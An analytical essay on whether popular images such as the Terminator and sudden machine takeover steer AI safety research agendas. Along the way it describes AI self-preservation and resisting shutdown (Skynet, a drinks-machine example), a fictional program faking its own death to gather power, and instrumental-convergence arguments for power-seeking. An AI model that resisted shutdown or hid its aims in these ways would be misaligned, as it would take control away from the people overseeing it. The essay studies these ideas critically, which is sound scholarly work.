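# How popular images of AI shape research agendas in AI safety

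## What is meant by an image, an agenda and steering

Popular images of artificial intelligence (AI) are pictures and stock scenes that people recognise without explanation, such as the metal man with red eyes or the computer that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Most come from fiction, and newspapers and advertisers borrow them freely. AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns machines that nobody has built yet, and some critics suspect that its research problems come from films.

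The suspicion matters because researchers and money are scarce. If popular images determine which problems get studied, the field will study some risks too much because they make good scenes, and others too little because they can't be filmed. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, produced in 2018 by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, with a Cambridge research centre, raises a similar concern. It warns that an over-emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robotics could overshadow existing problems, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased automated decisions and lost privacy. It also warns that research funding could go to the wrong places. The report is cautiously worded and draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, which did not measure where effort or money had gone.

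AI safety, as described in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), includes theoretical work on aligning advanced systems with human interests; technical work on making models robust, interpreting their inner workings and testing them for dangerous capabilities; and proposals for governance. People in universities, AI companies, non-profit institutes and government bodies do this work.

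### What AI looks like and what it does

Two popular images need separate treatment because one concerns how AI looks and the other what it does. The humanoid robot image depicts AI as a machine with a human-like body, as in *The Terminator* or the white plastic androids of stock photography. A sudden takeover is a scenario in which an AI system gains decisive power over humanity quickly, in one episode.

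An AI in fiction can have a human-like body without being hostile, or be hostile without having such a body, though people tend to treat the two images as one. C-3PO in *Star Wars* has a human shape, works as a translator and doesn't conquer anyone. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a self-improving military computer without a human-like body takes control of the planet. *The Terminator* shows both images in different characters. The assassin has the body, while Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war against humanity, is hardly ever visible. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the announcement of a Royal Society report, contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese stories, which more often feature a friend or a tool, such as the pudgy robot cat Doraemon. Japanese fiction also usually gives AI a body, but hostility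 is less common there.

A researcher can find the robot image ridiculous and still build a career around the takeover image. The two would also distort an agenda in different ways. The robot would draw attention to machines with bodies and away from systems that, as the Royal Society (2017) pointed out, are distributed and embedded in larger ones, such as software that helps doctors detect breast cancer. With the takeover image, researchers would focus on one system making one decisive move and pay less attention to a gradual loss of control, in which many smaller changes erode human influence. Evidence that one image steers research is therefore not evidence about the other.

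### A short chronology

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its robots are made of artificial flesh and blood and can pass for people. They revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The play contains both images, though the revolt comes only after a decade in which the world economy came to depend on robots and human births declined.

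*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is mainly about brains and neural circuitry, but one paragraph became famous. In it, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

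The paragraph mentions neither a robot body nor a war. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. This is a claim about growth in capability. Predicting a takeover also requires assuming that the system's goals conflict with human ones and that people cannot stop it.

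James Cameron's *The Terminator* followed in 1984. More than three decades later, the Royal Society report called it the image of choice for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued at length that advanced AI could endanger humanity without a malicious human directing it. By then the subject had both a scholarly literature and a film franchise, and most readers who came to one already knew of the other.

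### What counts as steering

A research agenda is the set of problems a field treats as worth studying, as shown in its papers, grants, posts and programmes. This definition is based on what researchers do because they often describe their field more broadly than they practise it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would agree that their field covers all harms from AI, but argue that in practice the same community often treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal and concentrates on catastrophic risks from future systems. Such boundaries affect what a field's members read, who works with whom and which experts politicians hear.

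In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) described AI safety more narrowly, as a field that had formed around the risk of extinction and whose characteristic work was forecasting and "value alignment" (matching a system's objective to what people want). They hoped the field would move beyond thought experiments about "paperclip-maximizing robots". The word "robots" is odd, because the thought experiment concerns a machine whose only goal is making paperclips, which it pursues at everyone's expense, and nothing in it requires a humanoid body. Their description is also five years old, and the field has since done a great deal of work testing existing systems.

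An image steers a research agenda if it causes the agenda to differ from what it would have been without the image. The size of the effect is the difference between the actual agenda and the agenda in a world that lacks the image but is otherwise as similar as possible. We can observe only the actual agenda, so every claim that an image did or did not steer an agenda is partly a claim about what the agenda would have been without the image.

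A₀ is difficult to imagine. If Cameron had never made his film, *Colossus* and *R.U.R.* would still exist, and newspapers might have favoured some other film, so the agenda could stay the same even if takeover stories as a class have a large effect. The counterfactual has to remove the whole class, and a world with computers but no stories about them seizing power is hard to picture. Comparing countries with different stories would come closer to a test. The Royal Society report listed cross-cultural comparison as work still to do, and even a good comparison would have to account for differences in the countries' universities and funders.

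Steering, as defined here, is not necessarily bad, because an image can direct researchers to a real problem. Some participants in the workshop on nuclear power said that public fear, which the image of the mushroom cloud had greatly increased, had partly helped because it pushed the people running the technology to make safety part of their culture.

A popular image of AI can affect a research agenda in four ways, which can have opposing effects. The most direct is by influencing which problems researchers choose. For example, a student who grew up on stories about machines that refuse to be switched off might decide to study shutdown. If this happens often, it should show in the topics researchers choose and the reasons they give.

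An image can also influence funding decisions by donors, ministers and programme managers, who may know the research only at second hand. The Royal Society report's account of this effect is about hype, in which a field attracts a disproportionate share of funds, at the expense of other fields, because it is prominent in certain narratives. That could describe AI as a whole drawing funds away from another science, but it does not show that an image such as the Terminator shifted funding from one kind of safety research to another.

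An image can also affect how researchers frame and test a problem once they have chosen it. Two teams may both study loss of human control, one by testing whether a single model deceives its overseer, the other by tracing how an organisation gradually hands over its decisions. The report gives an example from economics, where debate about the future of work goes wrong if it considers only robots that directly replace people and neglects new forms of business. The topic is the same in each case, but the image behind it determines what people look for. This effect is the hardest to see from outside, because a count of papers or grants by topic would not show it.

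Finally, an image can deter people. A scientist with a reputation to protect may be embarrassed to work on a subject that sounds like a film plot, though the same film could attract a donor. Good found it "curious" that people so seldom made his point about self-improving machines outside science fiction. Embarrassment would explain that, but so would the fact that computers in the 1960s could do very little. Deterrence is also steering, because it keeps a topic off the agenda that would otherwise have been on it.

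### Why resemblance is not causation

The usual evidence for steering is that the research agenda resembles the films. Both feature machines that deceive their makers, resist shutdown and seize resources. But this resemblance would also appear if the image and the agenda came from the same argument, or if the image came from the research.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser's forum handle, 2012), gives a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic AI risk up to 1993, including essays, plays, novels and technical papers. In 1951 Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Cameron's *The Terminator* came out 33 years later, so it cannot have given him the idea, but Čapek's *R.U.R.* had premiered 30 years earlier and could have. Dates can rule out a particular film as the source of the idea that machines might take control, but not fiction in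 general, because the idea appeared early in fiction.

The entries for 1966 seem to have a common source. In Jones's *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build intelligent computers until one machine takes over. The writer Cade argued in nonfiction that rivalry between nations would push each of them to hand decisions to a superior machine, and that this would end in a single authority over the whole Earth. One of them may have read the other, but it seems at least as likely that both reasoned to the same conclusion from the arms race they had lived through.

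Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is harder to reconcile with the view that fiction played no part. In it, a self-improving computer program learns to seek resources and protect itself, then fakes its own death so that it can gather strength in secret. Decades later, Bostrom analysed the same manoeuvre under the name "treacherous turn". We would expect this order if fiction feeds research, but also if anybody who thinks for long about a clever machine with hostile goals sees that it would do well to hide. The timeline isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it records when ideas appeared but seldom who got them from whom. lukeprog believed that the ideas had passed from person to person over many decades, but he also hoped the history would help show how often people reach such conclusions independently.

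The influence of research on images is easier to document. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry on a reference website, reports that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the film whose shipboard computer kills most of its crew. The resemblance between that computer and the machines safety researchers worry about is therefore partly a result of Kubrick having talked to a researcher. Other images have no obvious source in science or argument. Cameron traced the Terminator to a fever dream about a metal torso dragging itself along with kitchen knives.

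Good's case shows how hard it can be to trace the influence of science fiction on research. He had plainly read science fiction and used it in his thinking. He told his readers that it is sometimes worthwhile to take it seriously, and mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Yet his argument does not depend on the story, and it spread through papers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, opens his study of the intelligence explosion by quoting Good's paragraph. To show steering here, one would have to show that Good, or the people who took up his argument, would have worked on something else had they never read any science fiction.

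There are three main views of what sets the research agenda. The first is that popular images steer research because researchers and funders share their society's pictures of the future. Scholars in this tradition call these pictures sociotechnical imaginaries, meaning visions that a society holds in common and its institutions maintain. The second is that arguments set the agenda, such as the instrumental convergence argument that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, and that popular images mostly hinder the work by making it look like fiction. The third is that funders, available methods and institutions determine the agenda, and that popular images have little influence on it.

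## The view that popular images steer safety research

Scholars who think popular images steer research mostly work in literary studies or in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. The influence they describe comes from stories that researchers and funders share with everyone else, so they can hold this view without believing that anyone chose a research problem after watching *The Terminator*.

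### From public debate to research money

The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence made a version of this argument in their 2018 report. It drew on workshops that included AI scientists, literary scholars, historians, journalists and politicians. Participants first asked which stories about intelligent machines were most common and where they came from. They then looked for lessons in the public debates over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, and discussed how stories were shaping AI itself. Finally, they shared their findings with science communicators and artists.

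According to a Royal Society report, exaggerated hopes and fears about AI, together with an over-emphasis on humanoid machines, can affect what the public believes about it. Those beliefs may then contribute to a misinformed debate, with "potentially significant consequences for AI research, funding, regulation and reception". The Royal Society left out the word "potentially" when it announced the report to the press.

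In the Royal Society's account, stories influence official decisions because some policymakers respond to what resonates with the public and others come to believe the stories themselves. The account concerns regulation, but the same reasoning would apply to research budgets. A minister who finds killer robots absurd might still fund research on them if enough voters were worried.

An example from the workshop on earlier technologies shows how people's picture of a problem can change the work they do on it. People who see climate change as a problem of technology tend to favour technical remedies such as geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale). Those who see it as an environmental problem look to politics, economics and personal behaviour. AI could divide people in a similar way. Someone who pictures a machine seizing power would probably fund research on controlling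 machines, while someone who pictures careless companies would rather pay for audits and lawyers.

The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. The report's accounts of earlier technologies come from people who took part in the debates about them, and it acknowledges that these accounts reflect individual experience. Its passage on misdirected research funding cites no source. The report also calls for further studies, including a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers' careers and choice of research, and case studies of particular researchers.

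### How a shared vision becomes hard to abandon

The theory behind this view comes largely from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies. She and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne explain in *Shaping the future* that the concept was first about how nations' scientific projects fit their ideas of nationhood. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology could bring about.

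A popular image such as the Terminator doesn't become an imaginary in this sense just because millions of people recognise it. An institution must also maintain it or plan around it. The word "desirable" also seems to rule out a machine takeover, though Jasanoff allowed that technologies can point towards futures people want to avoid. An institute that exists to prevent a takeover would fit the theory well enough, because its staff share a vision of a future in which humans stay in control, and the takeover story describes what could ruin it.

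*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) gives the fullest account of how such a vision gains money and power. It analyses the national AI strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany issued between 2017 and 2021. These strategies are unusual because they announce budgets and rules but also describe the society that AI is supposed to produce.

The process starts when a vision makes some futures easier to imagine than others. All four governments described AI as an inevitable revolution. In 2018 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that it was happening today and not in 50 or 60 years. Once people accept this, they argue about who will lead the revolution and seldom about whether to have it. Conversely, the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) suggests that stories from underrepresented voices could help scientists and policymakers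 imagine new opportunities.

Institutions then adapt the vision to their own purposes. The German government promised AI for manufacturing, within ethical limits, and the Chinese government promised social stability through monitoring and early warning. The Trump administration presented AI as a triumph of free enterprise, while Macron spoke of human progress. Bareis and Katzenbach found that the governments told nearly the same story of an unstoppable revolution but described different futures.

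Governments then pay for research and business development, which turns the rhetoric into projects, infrastructure and organisations. Careers presumably follow, because new programmes have to hire people, whose skills and reputations then depend on those programmes.

Finally, the commitment becomes hard to reverse, which these scholars call lock-in. Bareis and Katzenbach borrow their description of the process from the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip. A technical option becomes a promise, then the promise becomes a requirement, until technologists feel obliged to work on it and others feel obliged to support them. A politician who has promised national leadership in AI can't easily announce that the money would have been better spent on something else.

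Lock-in is the least certain part of the account. The paper's abstract says that the investments yield a "lock-in function", but the discussion says only that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects". The paper adds that visions meet resistance and that governments fall. It focuses on the documents' rhetoric rather than their funding announcements, so it does not establish how much of the money depended on the vision. The differences between countries don't settle this either. Germany has a large manufacturing industry, so its government had good reason to fund industrial AI whatever it imagined about the future.

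These strategies concern the development of AI, so applying the theory to safety research takes a further step. Roughly, the argument would be that films make a machine takeover easy to picture, so a foundation or ministry that wants to reduce the risks of AI thinks of loss of control first. It would then pay for fellowships and laboratories, whose staff would spend years building tests for machines that deceive or resist their operators. Even if the staff all thought the films were silly, their training, equipment and professional standing would make it hard to switch to another risk. If this is right, asking today's researchers whether films influence them would miss much of the effect.

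### Rival visions of AI risk

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) applied the idea of imaginaries to AI risk. They distinguished three groups and read one text from each. For people who warn of human extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt or strictly control the development of superintelligent AI. For "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. For critical scholars, who study the harm AI already does, they chose the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

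They compared the texts on four dimensions:

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills humanity unless governments prevent it | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival come first; everyone loses if such an AI has the wrong goals | Markets reward the people who build things, and regulators get in their way | Communities share in leadership, authorship and pay |
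| Role of science and technology | A source of great progress and possibly of extinction | The solution to every material problem | A political activity, in which not building is an option |
| Human agency | Only urgent global coordination can avert disaster | Entrepreneurs bring progress if governments let them | Without organised resistance, AI deepens existing inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its author's preferred remedy. They argued that this leaves policymakers with too few options. They also saw signs of such thinking in policy. The 2023 US executive order, for example, triggered regulation when training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations. In their view, this treats danger as growing with a model's size and pays too little attention to how people use the model. They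 viewed Britain's AI Security Institute more favourably, which studies misuse and bias as well as deception and loss of control.

"Deterministic" is a strong word for texts that urge people to act. MIRI and DAIR both predict what will happen unless people act, much as a doctor might say that a patient will die without an operation. Comparing their rhetoric can't show whether these predictions are too confident, because that depends on the evidence for them. The study also set out to investigate how the three groups present AI's future as inevitable, so it isn't surprising that it found inevitability in all of them.

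The more serious difficulty is that one manifesto per group shows what each vision contains but not whether it has steered research. Nothing in the comparison shows that a funder moved a grant or a researcher changed topic because of these texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews to find out.

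Some details also count against the view. MIRI's text appeared two years after the executive order, so it can't have influenced the order. The text may express a much older vision, but then the evidence for that vision's influence has to come from older documents and the people who read them. MIRI also complains in the text that AI companies and researchers are not treating the problem seriously or effectively, which would be odd if its vision had captured the research agenda.

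The study also does not connect any of this to popular images. Its account of MIRI's text mentions neither robots nor films. Its discussion of Andreessen does mention The Terminator. According to the study, he associates his critics with outdated stories of that sort. Here the image serves to discredit people who worry about AI, which is nearly the opposite of what would support the steering view.

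The concept of an imaginary may also assume the influence in question. Oldenburg and Papyshev introduce imaginaries as rhetorical frames that "actively shape institutional agendas, funding priorities, and regulatory pathways". If this is part of the definition, anyone who calls a text an imaginary has already assumed that it influences funding. Jasanoff's phrase "institutionally stabilised" carries a similar risk. Researchers can use the label to summarise a finding about influence, but only after they have made that finding.

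### Present harms and "wishful worries"

Critical scholars say safety research neglects surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers, harms that are already happening and don't depend on forecasts about superintelligence. The people who suffer these harms seldom decide what researchers study. DAIR wants to change this by involving communities in research, from choosing the problem to publishing the results, and by paying them for their work.

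Popular images could contribute to this neglect without persuading anyone that bias is harmless. If people picture AI danger as a hostile machine, a woman whose benefits an existing program wrongly stops doesn't look like a victim of unsafe AI, and her case becomes a matter for welfare lawyers. The Royal Society suggested this might happen because compelling stories about such problems are harder to tell. An error rate that is several points higher for one group of claimants lacks the villain and climax of a takeover story. Critical scholars can therefore accept that future systems might be dangerous and still object that researchers have set their priorities badly.

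Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that warnings of extinction help the companies building AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. Ordinary hype tends to collapse when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promises and investors keep investing. On this view, claims about extinction help to sustain the excitement because they imply that the technology will be very powerful.

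Belsunces Gonçalves describes such claims as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay by David Brock. According to this account, the claims draw attention and resources away from algorithmic bias, environmental damage and job losses, and make the business leaders who voice them look like responsible guardians of the future. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned US senators in May 2023 about the technology his company was trying to build. Another of his ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and financial system for a world with advanced AI. The paper says the problem and the solution therefore both come from the same entrepreneur.

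Altman's commercial interest is a good reason to examine his warnings carefully, but it doesn't make them false. Many people who warn of extinction have no company to promote, and MIRI wants governments to stop the work that investors are paying for. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that positions vary but still sees a common programme that keeps control of AI in a few private hands, a description that fits Altman much better than MIRI.

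The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by leading figures in AGI, without counting grants or research papers. The sums it mentions, such as a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in April 2025, are investments in building AI. They may show that grand promises attract investors, but not that safety research on extinction took money from safety research on bias. The chronology also contains an error, which matters for an argument about cause and effect. The paper places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's testimony, but dates the letter to March, nearly two months before he testified.

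The crowding-out argument holds only if work on extinction and work on present harms draw money or effort from a common pool, and if a good part of it would go to present harms without the talk of extinction. This is plausible for a government institute with a fixed budget, whose director has to choose between hiring someone to study deception and someone to study discrimination. It is less plausible for a private donor who cares mainly about the survival of humanity, and who might fund pandemic prevention after losing interest in AI. Attention to one risk can also lead to attention to others. A politician who first hears about AI because of a frightening film may end up asking about facial recognition. Researchers have tested experimentally whether stories of existential risk reduce concern about present harms, and have counted safety papers by type of risk, but Belsunces Gonçalves relies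 on neither kind of evidence.

Even if these worries do draw resources away from other problems, that is a mistake only if the neglected problems deserve the resources more. Calling the worries "wishful" assumes that they do, because it treats the threat as imaginary. Belsunces Gonçalves supports this by citing doubts that AGI is feasible, but also notes that some researchers believe language models already qualify as AGI. A reader who takes those researchers seriously will see the shift of resources as sensible preparation.

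### What defenders of the view can reply

Defenders can say that a grant someone moved because of an image is the wrong kind of evidence to ask for. An imaginary is supposed to make some options unthinkable, and a proposal that nobody thinks of writing leaves no rejection letter. This is a fair point about archives, but the view can still be tested in other ways. If shared visions matter as much as the theory implies, funders with similar budgets and different visions should support different research. Interviews could also show whether people considered other risks and why they dropped them.

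Supporters of this view can also point out that the national strategies Bareis and Katzenbach studied contain both visions and budgets, often in the same document. It would be strange if governments had written one without thinking about the other. But influence could run in either direction. A government that had already decided to spend money on AI, perhaps because its rivals were doing so, would want an inspiring vision to justify the expense.

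Defenders of this view can best reply, I think, by conceding that arguments matter and asking why some attract much more attention than others. Readers of Good's 1965 paper mainly remembered its paragraph on the intelligence explosion. Perhaps that was the most important thing he wrote, but it may also have been easier to remember because they already knew stories in which machines outgrow their makers. If so, the image helped draw attention to the argument without supplying any of its premises. One could test this by comparing how many researchers took up arguments of similar strength with and without a familiar scene attached.

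## The view that arguments set the agenda and the images hinder it

Safety researchers usually explain their concern about advanced AI with an argument about goals and capability, and many of them see films about AI as an obstacle to that argument. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* sets out this position in full. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The article discusses a headline in which Stephen Hawking warns that the "rise of robots" may be disastrous, a kind of story often illustrated with an armed robot. According to the article, such stories describe exactly what AI researchers don't worry about, because they suggest that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious, evil and a robot.

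An AI system would not need to be conscious, hate people or have a body to cause harm. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. People don't hate ants, but they will destroy an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A system without a body could use an internet connection to make money on financial markets, manipulate politicians or pay people to do things whose purpose they don't understand.

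### How almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

The argument behind this position is instrumental convergence. Bostrom gave a leading version of it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), together with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal.

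An agent chooses actions that it expects to serve its final goal. Some things help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, having money and information, and preventing anyone from changing the goal. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says about staying switched on, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent that reasons well will therefore tend to seek all of these things, and we can predict this without knowing its final goal.

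A small example shows why the particular goal matters so little. Suppose a program controls an office drinks machine, and the staff can get only coffee, tea or nothing. If someone switches the program off, the staff get nothing. If it stays on, it can serve coffee or tea. An observer who doesn't know the program's goal might treat each of the three outcomes as equally likely to be that goal. The program then does better by staying on in two cases out of three. If the machine could make nine different drinks, it would do better in nine cases out of ten. This holds even if the program places no value on its own survival and is not hostile to the staff.

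In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes this reasoning precise by asking what an agent with randomly generated preferences would probably choose. He concludes that the claim that agents tend to pursue power has some truth, but may not predict much. If the drinks program has to choose between a machine that makes coffee or tea and one that makes juice or soup, neither gives it more power, so its choice depends on its preferences. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, such as a machine that can make every drink. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random desires but is more sceptical. He finds that an agent that reasons well is more likely to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires but, as Tarsney reads him, not to seek power.

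Tarsney names two of the further premises required to get from here to a catastrophe. One is that developers can't be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The other is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a desire for power would endanger humanity. He isn't sure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train such tendencies out.

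Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step. If something would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The drinks program could likewise value serving a drink at 1 and resisting the staff at −5, in which case it would let them switch it off, even though staying on would get a drink served. The argument ends in catastrophe only if many kinds of agent would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

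Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with such extreme preferences. Russell imagined a superintelligent system so intent on curing cancer quickly that it gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an already dated OpenAI language model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal suggests that a language model can understand what people mean by such an instruction. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, since a system can describe the right action in a chat and still take a different one when it has tools and a task to finish.

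The argument has gaps, but it doesn't have to be conclusive to justify research. The Future of Life Institute compares a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

### What the argument leaves out of *The Terminator*

The only part of the *Terminator* films that matters to this argument is a machine that is more capable than its makers and has a reason to stop them switching it off. The argument doesn't depend on androids, time travel or Skynet becoming self-aware. It doesn't need a long war either, because people might stand no chance against a far more capable system.

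The instrumental convergence argument also does not imply that a machine must gain control all at once, since an agent that benefits from resources could collect them over decades. A researcher who accepts the argument could therefore study either a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of control. But if Tarsney is right that the argument predicts most about agents close to absolute power, people who rely on it may picture something like a takeover even without the influence of films.

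### Why the image might put researchers off

The claim that films drove researchers away appears in an early research agenda on extinction risk. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons, one of which was that the idea had first become popular as a science-fiction trope and that recent media reports had relied heavily on sensational fiction, which they called "a deterrent for some academics".

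This is testimony from two researchers who knew the field in 2020. They didn't count or interview the academics who stayed away, and the other reasons they give could explain the gap without any films. Human survival is a hard goal for one researcher to pursue. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems of safety and ethics, so researchers were more likely to cite those as their reason for doing it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how researchers described their work. For example, someone could have studied how to shut a system down safely and written about factory machines without mentioning extinction. Embarrassment about films might encourage this, but it would then affect researchers' descriptions of their work more than their choice of topics.

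Researchers have complained about popular images of AI. Russell told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't do an interview until the outlet agrees not to put a Terminator on it. *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), an article on a London School of Economics blog, describes how the media used the Terminator to illustrate a Google employee's claim that the company's LaMDA system was sentient, and criticizes such tropes because they "divert and distract".

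However, people can make this complaint for opposite reasons. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* quoted AI researchers who feared that the film would mislead the public about the real dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that superintelligent systems were very far off, and Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called machines beyond human control an unrealistic prospect. Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI research, was glad to see fewer such images, according to The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*.

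These researchers complained that the Terminator exaggerated a remote danger, while many safety researchers complain that it makes a real danger look silly. Only the second complaint supports the view that the image keeps people out of safety research. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists to warn of existential risk, so his dislike of the films did not keep him away permanently.

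People who worried about AI did face ridicule. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* accused Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates of fuelling a panic, and cited science fiction writers as an example of people who misunderstand the technology. A young researcher who believed this would have concluded that worrying about AI was for outsiders.

In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell recalls an incident that shows how an image can hinder an argument. He and many other scientists had warned that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch millions of them. At a 2016 meeting at West Point, the US military academy, a senior defence official replied that his experts saw no risk of accidentally creating Skynet. The official answered as though Russell had warned about a machine disobeying people,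 when he had warned about what people could do with machines that obey them. But the conversation was about weapons policy, so it is not evidence that a researcher dropped a topic.

### Whether the stigma has faded

Existential risk from AI is now a much more respectable subject. Thorstad lists government institutes, leading AI companies and university centres among the organisations working on it, and several of the best-known AI scientists have voiced concern.

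*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some indirect evidence about AI researchers more widely. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. These answers are hard to reconcile with a strong stigma against safety work. However, people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and 43% considered catastrophic risks overstated. Field also didn't ask whether respondents would be embarrassed to work on the subject, and the survey has no earlier round for comparison.

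Field found that 63% of survey respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. He suggests that public debate often presents "cartoonish" versions of the concern, such as the Terminator, while few people discuss the technical literature. The survey did not test this interpretation. In the same survey, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least some of those who agreed had, at most, heard of instrumental convergence. They may have worked out the idea for themselves or got it from films.

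The association with fiction persists outside the field. *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, a 2025 article from the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, says governments and the public disregard AI safety because of these myths. The first is that artificial general intelligence is just science fiction. The university illustrated the article with a row of robots working on laptops.

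If such pictures were still in use in 2025, the subject can't have become respectable because they disappeared. AI systems had improved enormously in the meantime, which probably helped the subject's reputation more than any change in newspaper illustration. The pictures may have been a greater obstacle when researchers had no impressive systems to point to.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

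People who accept the argument disagree about whether to distance it from the *Terminator* films. In Vox's *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), an episode of the podcast *The Weeds*, Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and that stories about robots that deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem by making it sound ridiculous. She preferred to compare AI to the cigarette company Philip Morris, presumably because a company can do enormous harm in pursuit of profit without hating its customers.

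A pseudonymous writer, skluug, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, that Skynet doesn't hate anyone either. In the first Terminator film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet's reasoning is the same as in the coffee example, but it has nuclear missiles. According to skluug, AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, which both justifies concern and makes the story plausible. The writer adds that speakers who deny the resemblance and then describe machines exterminating humanity will only confuse their audience.

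Yglesias took the same side in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an article in his newsletter Slow Boring. He recommends the comparison only for Skynet, not for the androids that take up most of the screen time. He also likes that the films place Skynet in a military rivalry where no country wants to be the first to stop. One of his arguments is weak. He treats the annoyance of researchers who dismiss AI risk as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace the films, but those researchers might be annoyed because the films mislead people.

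Yglesias and skluug are right about Skynet's motive, and Piper's description fits other science fiction better. But she has a point about what audiences remember. Yglesias concedes that most people think of Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights, and people who remember that may conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody gives it a body. Which effect is larger probably depends on the audience, and neither side tested it.

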